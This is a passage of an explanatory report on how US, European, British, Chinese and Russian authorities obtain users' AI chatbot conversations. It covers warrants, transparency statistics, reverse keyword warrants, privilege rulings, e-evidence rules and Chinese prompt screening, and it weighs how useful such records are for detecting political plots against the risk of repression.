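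The reply is convincing for violence, provided that the provider hands over both sides of the conversation and corrects its mistakes, but it is much weaker for political plotting. Shooting schoolchildren is a crime in almost every country, whereas the people in power often decide what counts as subversion. A therapist also knows the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI may not know the user's real name.

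Providers would do better to keep the threshold tied to serious violence, even though this means they won't report most coups until very late. A lower threshold for political speech would catch a few more plotters, but providers would also report a great many people who were only talking about politics, and some of those reports would go to the government those people feared.

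## Court orders for chat records in the United States and Europe

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first publicly known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts, which a court in Maine had just unsealed. Homeland Security Investigations had been looking since 2019 for a person suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums that carried child sexual abuse material, according to heise online's *Precedent*. While talking to an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers.

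The agents did not know who owned the ChatGPT account, so they identified it in their warrant application by quoting its prompts and answers. They asked OpenAI for the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, describes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). The agents have since arrested a suspect, but the spreadsheet is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

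The text worked as an identifier here because the answers were long and distinctive enough to match only one account. Something similar could happen in a political case, but investigators would first need an informant to pass on text such as a speech that a fellow conspirator had drafted with ChatGPT. OpenAI might then trace the speech to an account, which might contain the rest of the plan.

Investigators who seek chat records usually already have a suspect's name. In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for a harassment suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, the FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled someone the suspect knew.

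### What US investigators need for each kind of record

The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits what communications and storage companies may disclose about their customers and sets a stricter standard for disclosing more sensitive records.

| Records | What investigators normally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, IP address, means of payment | A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval |
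| Other non-content data, such as detailed logs of activity | A court order based on specific facts |
| Prompts, answers and files | A warrant based on probable cause |
| Records needed to prevent death or serious injury | Nothing, if the provider agrees that there is an emergency |

Probable cause means a fair probability that the records contain evidence of a crime. This standard is a serious obstacle to investigating a plot early. Asking how a president declares martial law is not a crime, so a judge should refuse a warrant based on that question alone.

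The Act's text would let investigators obtain some stored content without a warrant, but in *Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that this was unconstitutional for email. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that the same reasoning protects prompts, since a user composes them and entrusts them to a company, as with email. The Supreme Court has not decided the point, and Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* treats it as an open question. OpenAI still requires a warrant for content. xAI's policy is worded more loosely and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

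Congress passed the Act long before chatbots existed, and lawyers disagree over whether it covers them. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. The agent who applied for the Maine warrant also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template.

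A ruling on 3 December 2026 makes her conclusion less certain. A federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. The judge was deciding whether to unseal documents in a lawsuit, and this finding does not establish that the Act doesn't apply.

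If other courts go further and hold that the Act does not cover chatbots, police may still need a warrant for content, because Warshak rests on the Constitution. Private litigants would benefit more, since the Act normally stops a provider from answering a civil subpoena with the content of someone's messages. A politician who sued a critic for defamation could then try to get the critic's chats from OpenAI. In its April instructions for civil litigants, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may object if they have not first tried to get the records from their opponent.

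### How often governments ask

The table gives the number of government requests and, in brackets, the number that led to a disclosure, if the company has published it. It leaves out OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025 and Anthropic's for 2024. OpenAI's latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) |
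| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Content requests to OpenAI rose about eighteenfold in two years, as the number of users grew and police learned that the records exist. The totals are still small for a service of this size. Google handles 60,000 to 70,000 search warrants a year in the United States, according to Courthouse News' *Colorado district attorney cannot serve Google with overbroad reverse search warrant* (2025). If police come to treat chatbots as they treat Google, requests to OpenAI would rise much further.

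OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests in the second half of 2025, but only 65% of non-content requests. One likely reason is that a judge has usually reviewed a content request before OpenAI receives it. OpenAI agreed to only one of the ten emergency requests, so investigators cannot rely on emergency requests to avoid getting a warrant.

Anthropic also counts requests to preserve records while investigators seek legal process. In the second half of 2025, it received seven of these, covering 29 accounts, and two requests for content, covering eight accounts. Some investigators evidently had records preserved that they had not yet obtained.

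The most important omission from the companies' counts of ordinary requests, for political plotting, is national-security demands, which American law allows them to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0–249 for the second half of 2025, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times its count of ordinary content requests. Anthropic publishes its range a year late, and its range for 2024 was 0–99.

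These demands include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which can require disclosure of content, and national security letters, which can require only limited information about a user's identity. An American agency seeking information about a coup in another country would be more likely to use FISA than a criminal warrant, because the plot might not break any American law. The published figures therefore provide the least information about the kind of demand most likely to concern a foreign plot.

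The reports do not show which offences investigators were pursuing, so readers cannot tell whether any request concerned a political conspiracy. They also exclude chats that police found on a seized phone or obtained from a user's employer.

### Asking for everyone who typed a question

An ordinary warrant covers the records of a particular suspect, while a reverse warrant requires a company to identify people who were at a particular place or typed a particular phrase. Police have used reverse keyword warrants to make Google identify people who searched for a victim's address. Pfefferkorn calls the equivalent for chatbots a "reverse prompt warrant".

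The Maine warrant was narrow. The agents had a prompt and no name, but they were looking for one user whom they already had good reason to suspect. A request for everyone who asked ChatGPT how to dissolve a parliament would be much broader, and would treat every student and journalist who had asked as a possible plotter.

Google received a demand closer to this in a political case. On the night before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, somebody planted pipe bombs near the Republican and Democratic parties' headquarters. Google cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation, but in 2023 the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two buildings. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes Google's objection that this would expose innocent people to scrutiny over politically oriented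 searches. In February 2025 a federal judge upheld a ruling that Google could not challenge the warrant's constitutionality before complying with it.

The FBI arrested a suspect in December 2025. The evidence it presented in court was mainly purchases of bomb parts, mobile phone records and number-plate reader data, not web searches. The keyword approach does not seem to have solved the case, even though investigators could search for the headquarters' names within a narrow period.

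Courts disagree about reverse keyword warrants:

- Colorado's supreme court held in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history under the state's constitution. It told judges to examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because searches involve free expression, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.
- In 2025 a Colorado trial judge quashed a keyword warrant because it sought too many records and placed an undue burden on Google.
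- In December 2025 Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld one. The lead opinion reasoned that people use the internet voluntarily and so cannot expect ordinary searches to stay private, according to Kim's *No Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Unprotected Google Searches*.

The Pennsylvania reasoning has looked weaker since the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber had made Google search its location records for phones near the scene. The government argued that users had given up their privacy by choosing to share their location with Google. The court rejected that argument six to three and held that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

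But the court left open whether the warrant in that case was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests the decision may affect keyword warrants too, but notes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid warrant even for location data. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had earlier held that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general warrants.

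No court is publicly known to have ruled on a request to identify everyone who typed a given prompt into a chatbot. Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote in July 2026 that each known demand to an AI company had targeted a particular suspect. OpenAI's policy requires a government to identify the accounts it wants, which gives the company grounds to refuse a broader request. OpenAI could probably comply with one, though, since it found the account in the Maine case from a few pieces of text.

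Google eventually avoided requests for location data by storing the data on users' phones instead of its own servers. An AI company can't fully do the same, because a prompt has to reach its computers before the model can answer. It could only shorten the time it keeps prompts.

### When a reverse search might find a plotter

Suppose South Korean investigators had asked OpenAI for a list of every user in the country who mentioned martial law in the two hours before Yoon declared it. The list might have been short and worth checking. But investigators could only have written that request after the declaration, because beforehand they would not have known which subject or which evening mattered.

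To detect a coup plot in advance, investigators would have to search months of prompts for a subject such as emergency powers, and they would get as many innocent matches as a classifier would. Reverse searches are therefore much better for finding out after an event who knew about it than for predicting one.

Orders to identify users by what they asked a chatbot are also well suited to repression. A government looking for a protest's organisers could ask who had requested help with a leaflet for it. This request could be more precise than one for plotters because the protest's date and place would be public. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wants AI companies to commit to resisting bulk demands. Such a commitment may matter more to dissidents than to conspirators, who have more reason to keep distinctive details out of their prompts.

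### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI showed that a court can order a company to preserve millions of people's conversations without suspecting any of those people of a crime. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that would otherwise have been deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles.

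OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who refused in June to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. EFF objected that the order overrode the choices of more than 300 million users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case.

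The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample of the chats, and settled for 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI then offered to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025 because even seemingly irrelevant chats could help in analysing the company's defence. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

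A sample of this size could contain evidence of a plot, but the newspaper's lawyers were looking for copied articles. Removing names also makes a suspicious conversation harder to follow up, though users sometimes identify themselves in the text.

The preservation order could matter more to a criminal investigation. A conspirator who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 had good reason to think it would soon be gone, but OpenAI kept it, and a prosecutor with a warrant could have asked for it. The chat was kept only because of when it was deleted, since OpenAI resumed deleting chats in the autumn. A prosecutor would also still have needed to know whose chats to request.

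### Whether chats can be privileged

Legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court, such as a client's conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, refused to extend this privilege to Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had asked Claude to write reports on possible defence strategies. According to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), federal agents had found the chats in material they seized from his home, so they did not need to ask Anthropic for them.

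According to the law firm O'Melveny, Rakoff gave two main reasons. The conversations were not confidential, so attorney–client privilege did not apply. Heppner also had not written them at his lawyers' direction, so they did not count as work product (material prepared for a legal case).

In another Manhattan fraud case, a defendant tried to stop OpenAI from handing over his chats. His lawyers argued that the request was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal privileged discussions. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered the objection, Inner City Press (2026) reported. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that she then refused to quash the warrant but left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular items later.

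In a civil case, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because the records were legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). A person preparing for a civil trial may thus have more protection than Heppner did, at least in that judge's court.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants much broader protection. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he pointed out that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, but that the law does not protect those conversations as it does those with a doctor or lawyer. He said he was "very afraid" that governments would use chat logs for surveillance, though he was willing to give up some privacy for collective safety. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* also quotes the historian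 Nils Gilman, who favours a privilege because society benefits when people can seek advice honestly.

Supporters of a legal privilege for chatbot conversations have a point about people who cannot afford a lawyer or therapist. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a confession is admissible needs to speak candidly, much as they would with a solicitor. But doctors and lawyers have professional duties to the people they advise, including confidentiality. OpenAI scans its users' conversations and can report them to the police, so it would have to accept much stricter limits on its conduct before it was comparable to a doctor or lawyer. The company also has a commercial interest in a privilege, because users who trust ChatGPT with more of their lives are likely to use it more.

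A well-designed privilege for AI conversations would probably protect few plotters. Attorney–client privilege excludes advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud, and an AI privilege could have the same exception. A minister could then claim protection for asking whether a decree was lawful, but not for asking how to backdate it. A court would still have to decide whether the exception applied, which could delay an investigation.

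Even when no legal privilege protects a chat, prosecutors have to prove what it means. Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht over a fire that grew into the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about fires caused by cigarettes to create an innocent explanation for himself. His lawyer says that chat logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene". If the prosecutors are right, he wrote the question expecting someone to read it later, and a careful conspirator could do the same.

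### Direct orders within the European Union

Before 18 August 2026, a French judge who wanted chats from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary would normally have needed help from the Irish authorities. Since then, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let judges and prosecutors send orders directly to a provider's designated office in another member state. Ireland takes part in the regulation, but Denmark does not.

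A prosecutor can order subscriber data for any crime. An order for content needs a judge's approval, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as most serious plots against a government would. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days and extend this by 30 days. A provider that ignores the rules can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

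The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store data for them if storage is a defining part of the service. ChatGPT saves conversations and files, but a lawyer could argue that storage isn't a defining part of it because people use it to get answers. A provider can also object that an order would force it to break another country's law, so the American dispute over the Stored Communications Act may matter in Europe too.

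The new rules have a weakness in cases of political repression. When a judge orders content from a provider in Ireland, the Irish authorities normally receive notice and can refuse on grounds including press freedom and fundamental rights. But the judge need not notify them if the suspected crime took place in the judge's own country and the suspect lives there. This exception would cover most cases arising from domestic politics. If a government with compliant courts accused a local journalist of subversion, the Irish authorities might never learn of the order. OpenAI could itself raise a concern about press freedom, but only based on the information in the order.

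An order for content has to specify a user or another unique identifier, such as an account name, so it is unsuitable for finding everyone who asked a given question.

### British powers over American providers

The UK has wide surveillance powers under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act's definition of communications includes data of any description and signals between a person and a thing, so British officials have less need to argue over whether talking to a chatbot counts as communication. Police can obtain communications data, the British term for non-content data, with an authorisation that normally comes from an independent office. An interception warrant for content needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner. Police can also ask a court to order the production of stored material.

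British users of ChatGPT get the service from OpenAI's American company, not its Irish one. Under an agreement with the United States that took effect in October 2022, British authorities can send orders for data in serious crime cases directly to American providers. OpenAI's policy recognises such agreements. Each order must target a specific person, account or other identifier, and cannot target Americans or people in the United States.

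British intelligence agencies can also intercept overseas communications in bulk and search them for subjects of interest, which in principle could reveal a plot that nobody suspected. But services such as ChatGPT encrypt the connection between user and provider, so someone intercepting the traffic may see that a ministry's network contacted OpenAI at 8:30 p.m., but not what anyone asked.

### What investigators can learn from a first suspect

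In publicly known cases, legal demands for chat records have only produced evidence of crimes that investigators already suspected. Ordinary warrants require evidence of a crime, and European and British orders for content require a target. Reverse warrants can identify an unknown person, but investigators must first know about an event or phrase. National-security demands may have revealed more, but outsiders can't tell from the published numerical ranges.

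Investigators who have identified one suspect can still use that person's chat records to find others, and could eventually uncover the whole plot. The account might contain a list of colleagues, a draft decree or a budget, each of which could support a warrant for somebody else. The account of the Chinese police user described by OpenAI would have been an unusually rich source, because it contained reports on the work of hundreds of people.

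Legal requests for chat records can come too late. Most foreign authorities outside the EU's and UK's arrangements must request content through a treaty between governments, which often takes many months, unless OpenAI accepts their order directly. A chat that a plotter deletes on the night of a failed coup may be gone if investigators take more than a month to identify the account and have its records preserved.

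Plotters who hold office may also control the people who would apply for the warrant. A justice minister in the conspiracy can keep prosecutors away from his own account while they request his opponents' chats. An independent prosecutor can reverse this, as in South Korea, but is usually appointed after a public crisis. By then the plotters have already acted, and the records can mainly help establish who knew what.

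## Chinese and Russian rules on AI service records

Chinese police can approve their own demands for evidence, whereas American police normally need a judge's warrant before OpenAI will show them a user's chats. The Chinese government also tells AI companies which kinds of prompts to screen for.

Suppose a provincial official in China wants to know how the Communist Party's Central Committee could replace the general secretary. She will probably ask a domestic chatbot such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao, because American companies do not offer theirs in China. OpenAI has still caught Chinese officials using ChatGPT. China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025, according to official figures carried by the news site Huanqiu.

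### Signing up with a traceable phone number

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, explain that Chinese chatbots commonly send new users a code by text message. Many accept only mainland numbers, which phone companies link to the owner's identity card. Even if an official leaves her name out of the chat, the police can find it from her phone number.

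Article 26 of China's Cybersecurity Law, the main rule on identity, requires companies to refuse phone service, online publishing and instant messaging to anyone who does not give a true identity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published the text in force since 1 January 2026 in English as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Regulators can fine a company that refuses to comply up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) or close its app. A chatbot is not clearly a publishing or messaging service, since the user is writing to software, but this hardly matters while accounts depend on phone numbers, because a plotter would need a phone registered to somebody else to stay anonymous.

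### Screening the question

The provider then checks the prompt for banned subjects. China's national standard for these checks, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, providers should use keywords and classifiers to screen what users type. It suggests a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of eight risks such as inciting subversion and separatism.

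The model should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or clearly meant to produce illegal content, and answer everything else. To test this, a provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system. The official's question could fall into either group. The party's charter explains how the Central Committee chooses the general secretary, so a student might ask the same question.

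The standard is a recommendation, but regulators can use it when they assess and register chatbots, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested how five services screened prompts. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 queries, and submitted each query to every service five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the services, which let them see blocked answers and where the browser sent data.

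| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | What the browser sent to servers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Security checks containing the full query |
| Kimi | 117 | The chat itself, plus browser settings |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Nothing observed |
| Qwen | 62 | User and session identifiers |
| Doubao | 14 | Conversation identifiers, warnings, country and IP address |

Four of the services consistently rejected certain questions before the model started to answer. All four rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" when asked in Chinese. The services were much less consistent in blocking answers already under way, which they did at least once for 349 queries but in all five runs for only 29. DeepSeek often withdrew its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer named Xi Jinping.

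Researchers at the China Media Project saw something similar when they asked DeepSeek's model about unrest in the city of Jiangyou. The model began a reply about the protests, and then the whole reply vanished.

A blocked prompt is therefore a poor sign of plotting. If naming the country's leader can trigger a filter, the flagged users must include many schoolchildren. Users also can't tell from a bland answer whether the provider has flagged their question. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots answered questions about the legitimacy of one-party rule with the government's own rhetoric.

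Some services also attach labels that could make later searches easier. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao assigns a numerical risk code, and that Qwen gave unblocked queries tags such as "Politics" and "Censorship". The tags may exist only to organise a user's chats, but an investigator with access to them could list everyone who had discussed politics without guessing their wording.

### Suspending the user and keeping the records

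Under the standard, a provider should announce that it will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. The binding rule is Article 14 of China's 2023 regulations on generative AI, available in translation as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). When a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

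OpenAI can choose whether to refer a user to the police, but a Chinese provider has a legal duty to report illegal activities, which can include inciting subversion. Asking a question is not obviously an illegal activity, though, and no company could usefully report every blocked prompt. If one in 1,000 Chinese users triggered a filter on a given day, providers would have to file 602,000 reports. They presumably have a narrower internal rule, which outsiders have not seen.

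Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law also imposes a reporting duty, but it covers banned information that users publish or transmit. It fits a social network much better than a private chat.

Article 23 of the same law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. The logs cover how the network ran and any security incidents, so they should help establish who connected and when. The article does not clearly require companies to keep the text of prompts. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep deleted chats for no more than 30 days.

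Other rules protect users, at least from the company. Article 11 of the 2023 regulations requires providers to keep prompts confidential, respond to deletion requests, and not illegally retain prompts that identify a user. The standard says users should be able to opt out of training on their prompts in no more than four clicks. If an official opts out, her prompts should not be used to train future models, but the company may still have them in its logs.

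### How the police can get the chats

Three laws oblige a provider to help the authorities:

- The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but the law does not require a judge to approve the request. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.
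- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret.

The secrecy duty would probably prevent DeepSeek from telling the official that state security had asked for her chats, whereas OpenAI normally notifies users before disclosing their data.

Article 8 of China's National Intelligence Law requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Chinese officials cite it when they object that foreigners read too much into the law, but a company could not realistically enforce it. No Chinese AI company has publicly fought a demand for chats in court, as Google did over the pipe-bomb searches.

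Under these laws, agencies may ask companies for help and companies must give it. The laws do not show how often agencies ask for chats, whether they ask about one account or thousands, or whether any agency has a permanent connection to a provider's systems. No one has observed the Chinese state reading DeepSeek's chats, and outsiders who write that it "reads" them are describing a legal power.

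### Rules issued in 2026

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A company that fails to stop, record and report banned information can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, if the consequences are exceptionally severe. This gives providers a strong reason to screen too much and keep too many records.

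China's new rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July. Article 12 requires providers to identify users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

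The same rules forbid providers from giving users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The ban should limit what advertisers and data brokers can obtain, but it is unlikely to cancel a company's older duties to the police. People confide in companion apps, so these services may hold franker remarks about a boss or a leader than search engines do.

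A draft cybercrime law could also make anonymous use harder. China's Ministry of Public Security consulted on the draft until 2 March, and it covers AI developers, among other businesses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). It would ban interference with real-name registration and strengthen the monitoring of abnormal online activity (Lexis China, *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law on the Prevention and Control*, 2026). In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, Nie (2026) argues that the law would effectively end technical anonymity because it would outlaw privacy tools for what they can do, regardless of the user's intent.

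The other proposal, published in July, is aimed at online bullying. But *Recent Developments in China's AI Data Security Rules* (Zhou and Li, 2026) points out that it would also give companies broader duties to monitor AI content and cooperate with the government.

### Cases that began with a published post

There appears to be no publicly reported case in which Chinese police questioned, detained or prosecuted someone solely for a political prompt. The known cases involving AI text began with something the user had published.

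China's first known ChatGPT arrest was in Gansu province in 2023. County police detained a man named Hong after spotting a false article that said a train crash had killed nine people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China announces first known ChatGPT arrest over alleged fake train crash news*. They had traced the article to a company he owned, so they did not need his prompts to find him.

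In a 2026 case from Sichuan province, the police had a user's prompts. Jiang (2026), in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, reports that officers on a routine online patrol found a false story on Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform, about a knife attack. A woman named Dong had produced it with Doubao, which ByteDance also owns. The police published a screenshot of her prompts but did not explain how they had obtained them. The prompts could have come from Dong, from her phone or from ByteDance.

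Dong's prompts partly supported her account. She had asked Doubao for a sensational headline, but also for a real event that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", and Doubao made up an event instead. The police accepted that she had believed the story but still gave her an administrative penalty. She had earned 15 yuan, about $2, from nearly a year of such posts.

Chinese authorities have also used stored chats as evidence against the people who ran a chatbot. Shanghai police detained two developers of a companion app, AlienChat, in April 2024 after explicit material was found in its chat histories. The court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. Both developers received prison sentences and appealed. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court adjourned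 the appeal in January to wait for expert opinions. The case was not political, but it shows that Chinese authorities can read a service's private chats in bulk when they investigate it.

Regulators also put pressure on providers in less drastic ways. In December 2025 they penalised an AI platform in Chongqing partly because its chat function had produced banned material (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025)). A national campaign that began in April 2026 removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products and closed over 26,000 accounts by early July, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a later count of 49,000 accounts removed or penalised. It is unclear from either count whether anyone lost an account because of what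 they typed to a chatbot.

The lack of a reported political case is weak evidence that none has happened. Chinese courts can try subversion and state-secrets cases behind closed doors, and police who got a lead from a chat could leave the chat out of the file and rely on a confession. Few people inside China could still report such a case. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* describes the country's independent civil society as "largely decimated".

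### No counts of government requests

No counts of official requests for users' chats, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, are publicly known for DeepSeek, Doubao or Qwen in mainland China, so the number could be ten or 100,000. ByteDance, Doubao's developer, knows how to compile such counts because it publishes them for TikTok, which it does not offer in mainland China.

Without counts of police requests, outsiders cannot test a critic's claim that the police routinely collect chats, or a company's denial. Even a rough total would help, because a few hundred requests a year would suggest ordinary criminal investigations, while a few million would suggest a search for unknown dissenters.

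Chinese providers also publish nothing like the American companies' threat-intelligence reports. If a Chinese security office used Qwen to plan an operation against a politician, Alibaba would have strong reasons to keep quiet. The public would probably learn of it only through a leak, a defector or foreign spies.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University found leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet-filtering systems. According to HRIC (2026), a human-rights group, the company is developing AI tools that combine people's internet activity, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they have done anything in public. AI prompts would be an obvious addition to such a profile, but there is no public evidence that Geedge has them.

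### What DeepSeek does with foreigners' prompts

In its privacy policy, DeepSeek tells users outside China that it stores their data in China. Ablove and colleagues saw their browser exchange chats with DeepSeek through servers in North America. Those servers belonged to Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for other websites, so their location does not reveal where the chats are stored.

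Foreign authorities have looked at this more closely:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data. The company had replied to its questions by denying that it operated in Italy or that European law applied to it.
- South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts, along with device and network data, to Beijing Volcano Engine, a ByteDance affiliate, without their consent. DeepSeek said it had used the company's services to improve security and had stopped sending the prompts.
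- Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as unlawful. She found that DeepSeek had not shown that it protected Germans' data in China to the European standard.

The Korean finding is the most informative because it concerns an actual transfer of prompts. Tests by Ablove and colleagues in March 2025 are consistent with it. They showed DeepSeek's site sending user and session identifiers to an analytics service run by the same ByteDance business. A Chinese agency that wanted a foreigner's chats might therefore have been able to ask either DeepSeek or ByteDance for them.

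Lithuania's state security department, the VSD, warns that DeepSeek collects prompts, documents, device data and IP addresses, and that Chinese law entitles the government to data held by technology companies. These authorities base their case on what the law allows and where the data goes. That is enough reason for a ministry to ban the app, but it does not establish that anyone has used it for spying. None of them has published evidence of a Chinese agency reading a particular foreigner's chats.

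According to the VSD, more than a million DeepSeek records, including chat transcripts, leaked shortly after the service became popular. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found the database open to anyone on the internet, so a hostile intelligence service could have copied it without help from DeepSeek or Beijing.

China's rules may matter most for political plots in other countries. If army officers in Africa or Central Asia used DeepSeek to plan a coup, Beijing could learn of it before their own government. It could then warn the president, back the officers or wait. If the coup failed, investigators in that country would also depend on Beijing for the records, because the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

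### Russia's register of online services

Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, keeps a register of "organisers of information dissemination", a legal term for online services that handle users' messages. Laws passed in 2016 require these services to store the content of messages for up to six months, and records of who sent them and when for a year. The services must give both to the Federal Security Service (FSB) on request, along with whatever it needs to decrypt the messages.

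Russian law generally requires the FSB to get a court order before reading private communications, a protection Chinese users lack, but this protection is weak in practice. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services could intercept phone calls directly, without showing the order to the phone company. This left the company unable to object. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case brought by a Telegram user, the court held that the storage and decryption duties violated the right to privacy. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, so the ruling was unlikely to change anything.

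It is less clear whether these duties apply to Russian AI assistants such as Yandex's Alice and Sber's GigaChat. The legal definition covers systems that receive, transmit, deliver or process users' electronic messages. A prompt is arguably such a message, but Yandex could argue that lawmakers meant messages between people. American lawyers have a similar dispute over whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The question probably matters less in Russia, because Sber is majority-owned by the state, Yandex depends on the government's goodwill, and investigators can demand records from either company in an ordinary criminal case.

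Unlike Chinese AI companies, Yandex has published totals of the government requests it receives. But the company also runs taxis, email and a search engine, so these totals reveal little about Alice, its AI assistant.

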